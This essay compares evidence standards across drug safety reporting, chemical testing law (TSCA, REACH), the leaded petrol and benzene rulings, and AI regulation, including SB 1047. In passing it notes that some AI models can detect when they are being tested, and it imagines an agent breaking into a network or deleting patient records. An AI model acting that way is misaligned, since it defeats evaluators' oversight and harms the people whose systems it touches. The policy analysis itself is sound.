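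Suppose 2% of the older patients in a heart trial would have a heart attack within a year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 3%. Two-thirds of the heart attacks among patients taking the drug would have happened without it, and no one can tell which ones from a single report. By contrast, Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is very rare and often caused by drugs. Even at a rate of five cases per million people a year, we would expect only about one case per century among 2,000 trial patients without the drug, so a single case deserves an urgent report.

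The rule did not have the effect the FDA wanted. Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, examined 160 randomly chosen urgent reports that the agency's cancer and blood disease office received in 2015. Only 22 (14%) were informative. Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, writes that more than half described side effects that the trial documents already listed. Only 38 met all three criteria for an urgent report, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway.

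The sample is small, but the informative share was almost certainly below a quarter. The office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. If 14% was typical, about 2,400 informative reports arrived each year among more than 15,000 others. The number of reports per drug under trial rose slightly after the rule meant to reduce it.

Companies had good reasons to keep sending unnecessary reports. A missing report could expose a company to legal liability, while most of the work created by an unnecessary one fell on other people. Urgent reports also go to every doctor taking part in the trials. If reading and filing a report takes 15 minutes at each site, one sent to 200 sites takes 50 hours in total. Jarow and colleagues blamed liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds for reporting groups of events. Changing the definition did little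 about liability or the differences between countries' rules.

The excess also makes real dangers harder to find. Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer who co-wrote the audit, told a 2017 conference that valid signals had become much harder to detect, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017). She also said companies that had invested in following the 2010 rule were sending far fewer reports, which suggests that companies willing to apply the threshold could do so. The FDA was still clarifying these duties in December 2025, when it issued two more final guidance documents, according to WCG, a clinical trials company.

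With driverless cars, by contrast, a low reporting threshold produced a manageable amount of noise. Car crashes are uncommon enough to be worth recording individually, whereas seriously ill patients often get worse whatever drug they take.

### Most side effects still go unreported

Doctors treating ordinary patients report far too few adverse drug reactions, although companies running trials send too many reports. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even severe reactions can go largely unreported, though the rate varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* says that Canadian hospitals recorded 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, over six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports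 of only 4%. It also describes an Australian hospital where 72% of severe skin reactions led to a report.

Incentives explain much of the difference. Companies are legally required to report and fear lawsuits, but in many countries doctors report voluntarily, without pay and often without being sure that the drug caused the harm.

With 94% of cases unreported, regulators would on average receive their first report of a new side effect at the seventeenth case. If doctors decided independently whether to report, regulators would still have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one report from 50 cases. Under-reporting therefore delays the discovery of an unusual reaction more often than it prevents it. It is a much bigger problem for measuring how common a reaction is, because ten reports might represent ten cases or 170, and reports might suddenly increase only because a newspaper had mentioned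 the drug.

Lowering the legal threshold for reporting would do little to reduce underreporting, because most unreported events already meet it. Regulators also need sources that do not depend on anyone deciding to report, such as hospital records.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Strict proof before sale also keeps useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in 1973. He found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He blamed the law for the fall and estimated that patients' net loss equalled a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

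Other critics described a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached British patients years before they reached Americans. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one British heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The American delay protected patients from that damage, but it also made them wait longer for related drugs that proved safe and valuable.

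Peltzman's comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the 1962 amendments. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before they passed, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even without them. The economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had also fallen in Britain, though less steeply, which suggests that the amendments caused only part of the American decline. A count of new drugs also gives a near-copy of an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

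Some of the lag came from slow paperwork, which has little to do with the standard of proof. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, the agency decided much faster, and American patients began to receive many new drugs before Europeans did.

A more lasting objection is that regulators notice the harm from approving a bad drug more than the harm from delaying a good one. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, everyone can see the victims, but people who die while a good drug is under review rarely know that it could have saved them. An agency that wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to demand too much evidence, although companies and patients push it to demand less.

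Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and expects it to confirm the benefit later. Shepshelovich and Amir (2018), in *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials*, report that cancer treatments approved without randomised trials were significantly more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. That risk may be acceptable for someone with months to live, who would lose a great deal by waiting.

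The compromise depends on companies producing the remaining evidence after they start selling the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008 through all routes, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to further studies. The FDA can still withdraw a drug, but taking a medicine away from patients is harder than refusing to approve it.

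### Drug-style approval for AI models

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said companies should convince a federal regulator that new AI models are safe before releasing them. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him describing drug approval as about $1 billion worth of work and "the very least we should have for AI". In a November interview, he asked for "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*. He compared releasing models first and suing later to how governments had treated thalidomide.

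His proposal would settle who has the burden of proof. Deciding what evidence would meet that burden is much harder, because a general-purpose model lacks three things that make drug trials possible.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness, at a stated dose and in certain patients, and weighs the benefits against the risks for those patients. The same AI model, by contrast, may tutor children, write software and help criminals commit fraud. To decide whether it does more good than harm, a regulator would have to add up effects that have no common measure and depend on who uses the model. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that professional standards and the threat of lawsuits constrain them. AI has few comparable institutions.

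A drug trial also has measurable endpoints, such as survival or blood pressure. Most of the possible harms are familiar too, so researchers know to check for liver damage, for example, and how to measure it. Many of the gravest harms people fear from AI have never happened, and testers who try to provoke bad behaviour mostly look for what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, a problem that drug trials don't have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the immaturity of AI evaluation as a reason to accept a broader range of evidence than the randomised trials favoured in medicine.

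Drug trials can't reliably detect very rare harms either. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure excludes only rates above about one in 1,000. The FDA accepts this limitation partly because it can withdraw a drug later, which no regulator can do with an open-weight model once it has been released.

The third difference is that a drug's formula stays the same. The tablet a patient buys contains the molecule that researchers tested, so results from thousands of people can be combined. An AI developer may change a model after release, and customers can train it further or connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs fresh approval. It could not require approval for every change without reviewing continuously, but if it required none, the original test results would soon apply only to a version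 no longer in use.

Approval before sale may also come too late for AI. A failed drug harms nobody if it is never sold, but someone could steal an unreleased model, or its developer could use it internally. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes controls that start before training, modelled mainly on aircraft certification. A company planning to train a model above a computing threshold would first need authorisation. During training, the regulator would list specific requirements and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only after it passed.

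This is more practical than asking whether a model does more good than harm, because it replaces one impossible question with several narrower ones. But someone still has to write requirements that cover the important dangers and find reliable experiments to test each requirement. *Certified Safe* lists both tasks as major unsolved challenges, along with unauthorised internal use and the weakness of computing power as a threshold.

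Some features of the AI industry do suit approval regulation. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and the data centres they need are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell accept that approval regulation could suit AI better as testing methods develop, and say they have not shown it to be impossible. The FDA already reviews AI software with a single medical purpose, such as detecting strokes on brain scans, which suggests that the generality of the largest models is a bigger obstacle than the use of AI.

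Opponents make an argument much like Peltzman's. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that delaying one frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy and do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease. It adds that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers and long reviews. A high computing threshold would exempt most small developers, which answers much of the second objection. The first is harder to dismiss, because a one-year review that is tolerable for a drug with a long patent would outlast the period in which many AI models are competitive.

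The label "FDA for AI" can also hide the fact that a scheme requires no proof. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, made the comparison in May 2026, but *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the draft order was voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Later that year the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had held back models without anyone knowing what would make them safe enough to release. Drug companies, by contrast, know what kind of study they have to submit.

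### Borrowing the reporting rules

The reporting rules are easier to adapt to AI than the approval rules, because they do not require anyone to calculate a model's overall benefit. The device standard suits AI agents particularly well because it covers malfunctions that would be likely to cause harm if they recurred. If an agent deleted a hospital's patient records and the staff restored them from a backup, such a standard would still require a report.

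AI incident reporting should also include the 2010 rule's distinction between common and rare events. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. A chatbot with 100 million users would then have about 20,000 such users a year even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. As with heart attacks in older patients, individual reports would reveal little about the cause, so the developer would need to compare rates between groups. An agent breaking into a company's network without instructions is more like a case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, because it would hardly ever happen by coincidence. It makes sense to require urgent reports of single events like this and periodic analysis of the common ones.

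Such reports would still not measure how risky AI is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported. Developers could easily include usage figures in their reports. Estimating the share reported is harder because it requires an independent record to compare with the reports, and most uses of AI have no equivalent of the hospital files that revealed under-reporting in medicine.

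## Industrial chemicals: when evidence of risk was needed before a test could be ordered

Companies must test new drugs before selling them in the United States, but Congress never imposed a similar duty on makers of industrial chemicals such as solvents and flame retardants. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the EPA could make companies test a chemical only after gathering evidence that it might be dangerous, or that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. By 2005 the agency had required tests for 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals on its list. Congress loosened the evidence requirement in 2016, ten years after the European Union decided to make companies supply safety data as a condition of selling chemicals.

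### Evidence first, tests later

To order a test under the original Act, the EPA had to find that:

- the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment had, or might have, substantial exposure to it;
- existing data were too thin to predict its effects; and
- testing was necessary to obtain the missing data.

It then had to issue a formal regulation, called a test rule. That meant publishing a proposal, considering the industry's comments and defending the final version in court if a company sued.

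The requirement was partly circular. A chemical's risk depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people, and the test was meant to measure toxicity. If a chemical hadn't been tested, the EPA usually had to base its case on tests of chemicals with a similar molecular structure, if there were any.

The alternative route, through production and exposure, required no evidence of toxicity. But EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that exposure was particularly hard to document. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that they needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, whether they breathed it in or absorbed it through the skin, and how much of it they were exposed to and for how long. The agency had to estimate most of this because it lacked the staff and equipment to take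 measurements in thousands of factories and homes.

### 185 chemicals in 29 years

About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. In 1991, the GAO report *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* found that the agency had received test results for only 22 chemicals since 1976 and had assessed the results for 13 of them.

The 185 chemicals covered by 2005 average about six a year, while companies were introducing roughly 700 new ones annually. Officials said a test rule took two to ten years to finish. A 2013 GAO report, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, put the time at three to five years, and companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the testing.

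The shortage of test rules mattered more because companies mostly hadn't tested their chemicals voluntarily. In 1998 the EPA looked for six basic kinds of screening data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. Only about 7% had all six, and 43% had none.

The Act also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals. A company that learned its chemical might pose a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, but it had no duty to investigate, so running a test could create legal trouble that the company would otherwise avoid. An AI law that required developers to report test results that indicate danger, but not to run tests, would create the same incentive.

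New chemicals received a little more scrutiny. Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before they started production, and the agency could restrict a chemical that it had too little information to evaluate. But 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data, according to *Chemical Regulation*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Stephenson, 2009). The EPA filled the gaps with computer models that compared new chemicals with tested ones of similar structure. It believed the models raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, though only limited studies supported this.

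### Why some filter was necessary

Testing every chemical would have been expensive. The EPA estimated that tests on one solvent, mesityl oxide, would cost its makers between $1.9 million and $2.8 million, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1987). At that price, testing 82,000 chemicals would have cost more than $150 billion, much of it spent on substances that are harmless or that hardly anyone encounters.

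Testing requirements can also keep useful products off the market. By 2005 companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 of the 32,000 notices they had submitted for new chemicals, sometimes after the EPA indicated that it wanted tests or restrictions. Some of the withdrawn chemicals were presumably safe. Officials told GAO that companies often dropped a chemical with uncertain sales because they might never recover the cost of testing it.

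TSCA was still a poor way to select chemicals for testing, because a regulator that needs evidence before it can order tests will tend to pass over chemicals nobody has studied. GAO recommended that Congress consider letting the EPA require data on any chemical with a substantial production volume if testing was necessary. Companies already know how much they produce, so a production-volume trigger needs no investigation.

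### Faster without findings

The EPA obtained data much faster when it didn't have to establish risk or exposure first. It began negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies in 1979, but a federal court ruled in 1984 that it could not use these as a substitute for test rules. The agency therefore introduced consent agreements in 1986, which it considered legally binding. Testing under a consent agreement usually began in less than a year. The EPA attributed the difference in speed largely to not having to make those findings, although the comparison with test rules is biased in favor of the agreements because only willing companies signed them. Consent agreements covered about 60 chemicals by 2005.

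A voluntary programme that began in 1998 covered many more chemicals. Companies provided basic data on high-volume chemicals from a list of about 2,800. By 2005, however, some 300 high-volume chemicals had no company willing to supply data, and more than 200 still had none in 2009. Officials said compulsory testing was the only practical way to get this information, so they had to return to test rules.

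### How much suspicion was enough

Chemical companies argued that the EPA should have to show that a risk was more likely than not before it could order tests. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the question in 1988 in a case about 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), which is used to make metal soaps and other industrial products.

No consumer product contained EHA, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. Studies suggested that EHA and similar chemicals caused liver damage and fetal malformations in laboratory animals, and that some of the similar chemicals caused cancer. The EPA reasoned that workers might spill EHA on their skin. The industry replied that the workers wore gloves, and submitted a survey of glove use and a study of how well glove materials kept chemicals out.

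In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), Chief Judge Wald ruled for the EPA, holding that it needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk to order testing. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the agency require testing of a chemical that "may present" such a risk, but restrict a chemical only if it "presents or will present" one. Wald also cited a congressional report stating that if the EPA could already establish the risk, it should regulate the chemical instead of requiring tests.

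The agency needed more than a hunch, but it could infer exposure from the way factories handled EHA, without documenting a spill. Even a single exposure might be enough to justify a test, since one dose of some chemicals can harm a fetus.

This standard is close to reasonable suspicion and well below the preponderance of the evidence that the companies wanted. But the Act also required the EPA to support its findings with "substantial evidence", and judges applied that phrase more strictly to test rules than to most agency decisions. The agency could order tests without proving that EHA was dangerous, but it had to document its concerns thoroughly enough to withstand a legal challenge from the industry.

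Lowering the standard of proof did not make testing quick, because the EPA still had to take every finding through a formal rulemaking. A committee of government scientists recommended EHA for testing in May 1984. The EPA proposed a rule a year later, issued the final version in November 1986 and received the last results in June 1988. The process took four years, less than half of it spent on testing, even though the agency won every dispute about its power to order tests.

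### The asbestos ban

The EPA needed much more evidence to restrict a chemical than to order tests on it. It had to show that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk and that it had chosen the "least burdensome" adequate restriction. Asbestos should have been an easy case, since scientists had studied it for decades and knew that it caused lung cancer. The EPA started work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 announced a gradual ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million, which is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

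The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in 1991. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) accepted that asbestos was toxic but objected mainly that the EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation under the Act. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, so it could not show that a ban was the least burdensome option.

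Smith also criticised the agency's figures. The average for the whole ban obscured the cost of banning asbestos pipe, which would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million each. The EPA had counted benefits only up to 2000, then justified the expense by citing later benefits it had not counted. It had also declined to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known carcinogens.

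Several of these criticisms were fair. A ban that makes factories switch to another carcinogen might save nobody, and $43 million could probably save more than one life if the government spent it elsewhere. But the EPA had already worked on the rule for ten years, and the court also wanted it to work out the costs and benefits of each milder option. Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency never again tried to use its original TSCA powers to prohibit a chemical. It had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976.

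The ruling also made testing less useful, because if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unlikely to succeed in banning a less notorious chemical over a few bad test results. Companies or their customers might still act on the results, but the EPA would struggle to force them to.

### Test orders since 2016

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA after years of complaints about the EPA's slow progress. The agency must now designate chemicals as high or low priority and evaluate the risks of each high-priority one within three years, with a possible six-month extension. If it needs more data for an evaluation, it can order companies to produce them without issuing a regulation or finding that the chemical may be dangerous. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies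 still imported.

The EPA lacked toxicity and exposure data for 58 of the 83 chemicals it had chosen for risk assessment in 2012, according to Chemical Processing's *Government Accountability Office Attacks EPA Program*.

The first court ruling on the new power still went against the agency. In December 2019 the EPA had given high priority to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that companies use to make other chemicals. In March 2022 it ordered tests of whether long-term exposure harmed reproduction in earthworms and birds. The bird test involved feeding the chemical to northern bobwhite quail, at an estimated cost of $288,283. The Vinyl Institute, a trade association acting for the manufacturers, challenged that test.

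In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Henderson (2024) rejected the argument that the EPA first had to show birds encountered the chemical at potentially toxic levels. The Act makes manufacturers responsible for producing safety data, and she thought the industry was trying to reverse that burden. She also accepted speed as a good reason for using an order instead of a regulation. One of the three judges did not join these two parts of the opinion.

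The court nevertheless cancelled the order in July 2024 because the EPA had not publicly explained why existing information was inadequate. Under the Act, the EPA must state in writing why it needs new data, and it must consider other methods before requiring tests on vertebrates such as birds. In the order, the EPA said only that no suitable alternative was available. The details were in spreadsheets that the industry saw only after it sued. For example, one computer model the EPA had considered predicted harm to aquatic species and another predicted cancer in humans, so neither could be used for birds. Henderson refused to consider the spreadsheets because the EPA had not made them public when it issued the order.

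The court might have upheld the order if the EPA had included a few more paragraphs of explanation. The requirement to explain is also reasonable, since a company can more easily point out a study the agency missed if it knows which ones the agency has read, and unnecessary tests kill animals. But the ruling came more than two years after the order and a year after the evaluation's June 2023 deadline. Although Congress no longer required the EPA to show that a chemical might be dangerous before ordering a test, the agency still had to prove that it needed the test.

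Missing data are only one cause of delay. An agency with too few toxicologists will be late even if its evidentiary standard is low. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for new and existing chemicals since 2016, and attributed part of the problem to gaps in workforce planning.

### Europe's rule: no data, no market

The European Union put the burden of providing data on companies, a principle it summarises as "no data, no market". Its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals (REACH), which took effect in June 2007, requires a company to register any chemical that it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The registration must include data on the chemical's properties and its effects on health and the environment, with more data required at higher tonnages.

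Regulators therefore don't need any evidence of danger before they receive basic safety data. Weight is a crude measure of danger, much as computing power is for AI models. A company must register a tonne of a harmless pigment but not 900 kilograms of a potent poison. But weight is easy to measure and hard to dispute, which avoids disagreements like the four-year one over gloves.

For the most hazardous substances, REACH goes further and can require a company to obtain authorisation for each use. Stephenson explains that the company must show either that it can adequately control the risks or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. The company would therefore have to justify continued use, whereas under TSCA the EPA had to prove that a ban on asbestos was worthwhile.

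REACH is less strict than its slogan suggests. The EU phased in registration over 11 years, starting with the largest volumes and the most hazardous substances, and the final deadline for chemicals already on the market was in 2018. Companies could keep selling those chemicals in the meantime. They also need the European Chemicals Agency's permission for many of the longer animal studies, so they can register a chemical with a proposal for a test instead of its results.

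The quality of the data has been a bigger problem. Before it registers a chemical, the agency checks that the company has filled in the required parts of its file, but not that the science is sound. Companies found they could meet the deadline with weak studies, or with unconvincing arguments that data on a similar chemical was enough. The law originally required the agency to examine at least 5% of files more closely. The EU raised that minimum to 20% in 2020 because so many of the examined files lacked required information.

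REACH thus made companies responsible for supplying data but left regulators to find out which data were bad. The European agency is still in a better position than the EPA was before 2016, because it can demand a missing study without first showing that the chemical might be dangerous. But it needs enough expert staff to read what companies send, as would a regulator that required every AI developer to submit test results.

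### Leaded petrol: acting on suggestive evidence

Two American disputes from the 1970s concerned how certain an agency must be before it restricts a substance. One began in 1973, when the EPA required refiners to gradually reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead was known to be poisonous at high doses, but people also absorbed it from food, water and old paint, and no single study had established how much harm lead from car exhausts did.

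In January 1975 a panel of three D.C. Circuit judges struck down the regulations by two votes to one. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the majority required the EPA to find, with supporting facts, that exhaust fumes added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies. The EPA also had to find that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

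The full court reheard *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* and upheld the regulations in 1976 by five votes to four. Judge Wright began his opinion by observing that people's power to change their environment has grown much faster than their ability to foresee the effects. He concluded that "endanger" covers a threat of harm, not just harm that has already happened. The EPA could therefore rely on suggestive results from several imperfect studies and did not have to prove each step from the exhaust pipe to the illness. Wright added that a small chance of a great harm could count as a danger, and so could a large chance of a smaller harm. The formula *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*) makes the same trade-off between probability and harm.

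Later evidence supported the EPA. Average blood lead levels in Americans fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as sales of leaded petrol declined. But one success does little to show how often suggestive evidence turns out to be wrong. Four of the nine judges also thought the agency had not adequately justified its decision.

### Benzene: a significant risk

The Supreme Court was more demanding four years later in a case about benzene, an industrial solvent. *Leukemia in Benzene Workers*, a follow-up study by Infante, Wagoner and colleagues, had found five times as much leukaemia among people exposed to benzene at work in the 1940s as in comparison groups. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, lowered the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

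OSHA had little evidence about exposures of 10 ppm or below, because most known cases involved higher levels. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as the industry could manage.

The Fifth Circuit, which would later reject the asbestos ban, struck down the new limit. Environmental Law Reporter's *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011) explains that the court wanted OSHA to estimate the costs and benefits and show a reasonable relationship between them. The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the limit in July 1980, but for a different reason. Its leading opinion stated that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA must find a significant risk of harm in existing workplaces before it sets a new standard. The Court considered the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best", in the words of Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial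 Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980).

OSHA reintroduced the 1 ppm limit in 1987, by which time it had better evidence. AIHA's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) reports that animal evidence had been "limited" until a government study found clear signs that benzene caused cancer in rats and mice. The study's doses were roughly comparable to the old workplace limit. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) found 3.4 times the expected number of leukaemia deaths in a group of exposed workers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.4. It also estimated each worker's total exposure, which helps work out the risk at lower levels.

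### Deaths from the delay

The 1 ppm limit came nine years later than OSHA had planned. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimates that exposures above 1 ppm during those years will eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional leukaemia deaths. The estimate combines figures on 238,000 workers in seven occupational categories with risk estimates from three studies of benzene and leukaemia. About 9,600 of the workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm.

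The top of the range is 16 times the bottom, mainly because researchers disagreed about how dangerous benzene is and had to guess at many workers' exposure. The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the dose causes a tenth of the deaths. Regulators often make this assumption about carcinogens, but it was part of the dispute between OSHA and the industry, so the estimate can't prove that OSHA was right about low doses. Later research makes harm at low doses more plausible. *Occupational Exposure to Benzene and Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma in a Population-Based Cohort* cites evidence that benzene can damage the blood even below 1 ppm.

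The Supreme Court does not deserve all the blame for these deaths. The 370 most heavily exposed workers were already above the old limit, which better enforcement could have addressed. OSHA also took seven years after the ruling to issue a new standard, and the need for better evidence probably explains only some of that time. However, the estimate leaves out deaths from lymphoma and aplastic anaemia (bone marrow failure), which the researchers expected to increase the total.

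### The case for the benzene ruling

OSHA's reasoning would have justified the strictest feasible limit on any carcinogen, however small the risk. Industry could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent very few deaths, and OSHA would have had no clear basis for deciding which carcinogens to regulate first. Requiring an estimate of the risk helps prevent such waste and makes the agency's priorities easier for others to check.

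The ruling also required less proof than its critics sometimes suggest. The leading opinion said that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could err on the side of overestimating the risk. It said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well worry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes. OSHA lost the benzene case largely because it had not tried to show that 10 ppm posed a significant risk. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court declined to make OSHA weigh costs against benefits (Nordstrom, 1983, *Cost-Benefit Analysis*).

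The benzene and petrol rulings therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Wright's petrol opinion mainly addressed how strong the evidence of a danger must be, while the Supreme Court's benzene ruling mainly addressed how large the danger must be. An agency can rely on suggestive evidence and still give a rough estimate of how many people are at risk.

Even a rough estimate of risk requires some data, and a poorly studied hazard may have none. It may be reasonable to make an agency wait for those data before it imposes a limit that costs an industry hundreds of millions of dollars. But if the agency also had to show a significant risk before ordering a $300,000 study, it might never get the data.

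## California's 2024 veto and the argument over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to test their most expensive models for dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had already objected that there was little evidence of the disasters the bill aimed to prevent, but testing was one of the most likely ways to get that evidence. Researchers have since argued over how much evidence lawmakers need before they regulate AI, and whether requiring tests calls for as much evidence as imposing a ban.

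### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, lists the harms the bill targeted as automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons.

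According to Inside Global Tech, *SB 1047* would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with procedures for avoiding critical harms. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and add reasonable safeguards. The bill's late text also required an independent audit every year from 2026 and prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents.

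An early version of the bill exempted a developer from some duties, such as the shutdown requirement, if the developer determined that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous ability in its model. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing this exemption. Without it, the duties to test, document and audit depended only on the model's cost, so they applied without anyone first having to judge how dangerous the model was. Only the ban on release required evidence about the model's risk.

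Supporters thought SB 1047 was modest. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it created no licensing system. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi summed up most of the bill's duties as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

### Objections from Congress

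Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024. In her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties or created weapons. She thought the bill largely ignored misinformation and discrimination, for which there was ample evidence. A week later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House raised their concerns in a letter to Newsom. Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* calls this an unusual step into state politics. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

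Lofgren's best argument was that no standardised tests could show with confidence whether a model was able to cause a critical harm. A developer's liability would also depend partly on following official guidance that did not exist, so a company could pay for extensive testing and still not know whether it had complied. This is a serious objection to the bill's penalties and its ban on release, but a much weaker one to disclosure. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements.

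The case against the bill also relied on forecasts. Lofgren warned that companies might leave California or stop publishing open-weight models. She cited Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe, which is some evidence, but less than she was asking Wiener to provide.

In his reply, which Safe Secure AI (2024) published, Wiener referred to "substantial evidence of these risks" and said the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was concerned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Lofgren was looking mainly for evidence of harm that had already happened, while Wiener also counted expert judgements that harm could happen.

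### Newsom's reasons

Evidence was only one of the grounds for the veto. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

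The first objection suggests that the bill covered too few models and the second that it covered too many uses, an inconsistency that Wiener pointed out. The second objection makes sense for a hiring tool, whose risks depend on where an employer uses it, but less so for weapons, because a model that can help a terrorist can do so through an ordinary chat window.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a disaster before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he suggested that regulators might look at a system's "actual risks" instead of its cost. Those risks would be a better trigger for regulation if someone had already measured them. Otherwise, a law that covered only models known to be risky would leave companies free not to find out whether their own models were.

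Much of Silicon Valley also opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so the argument about evidence may not have been decisive.

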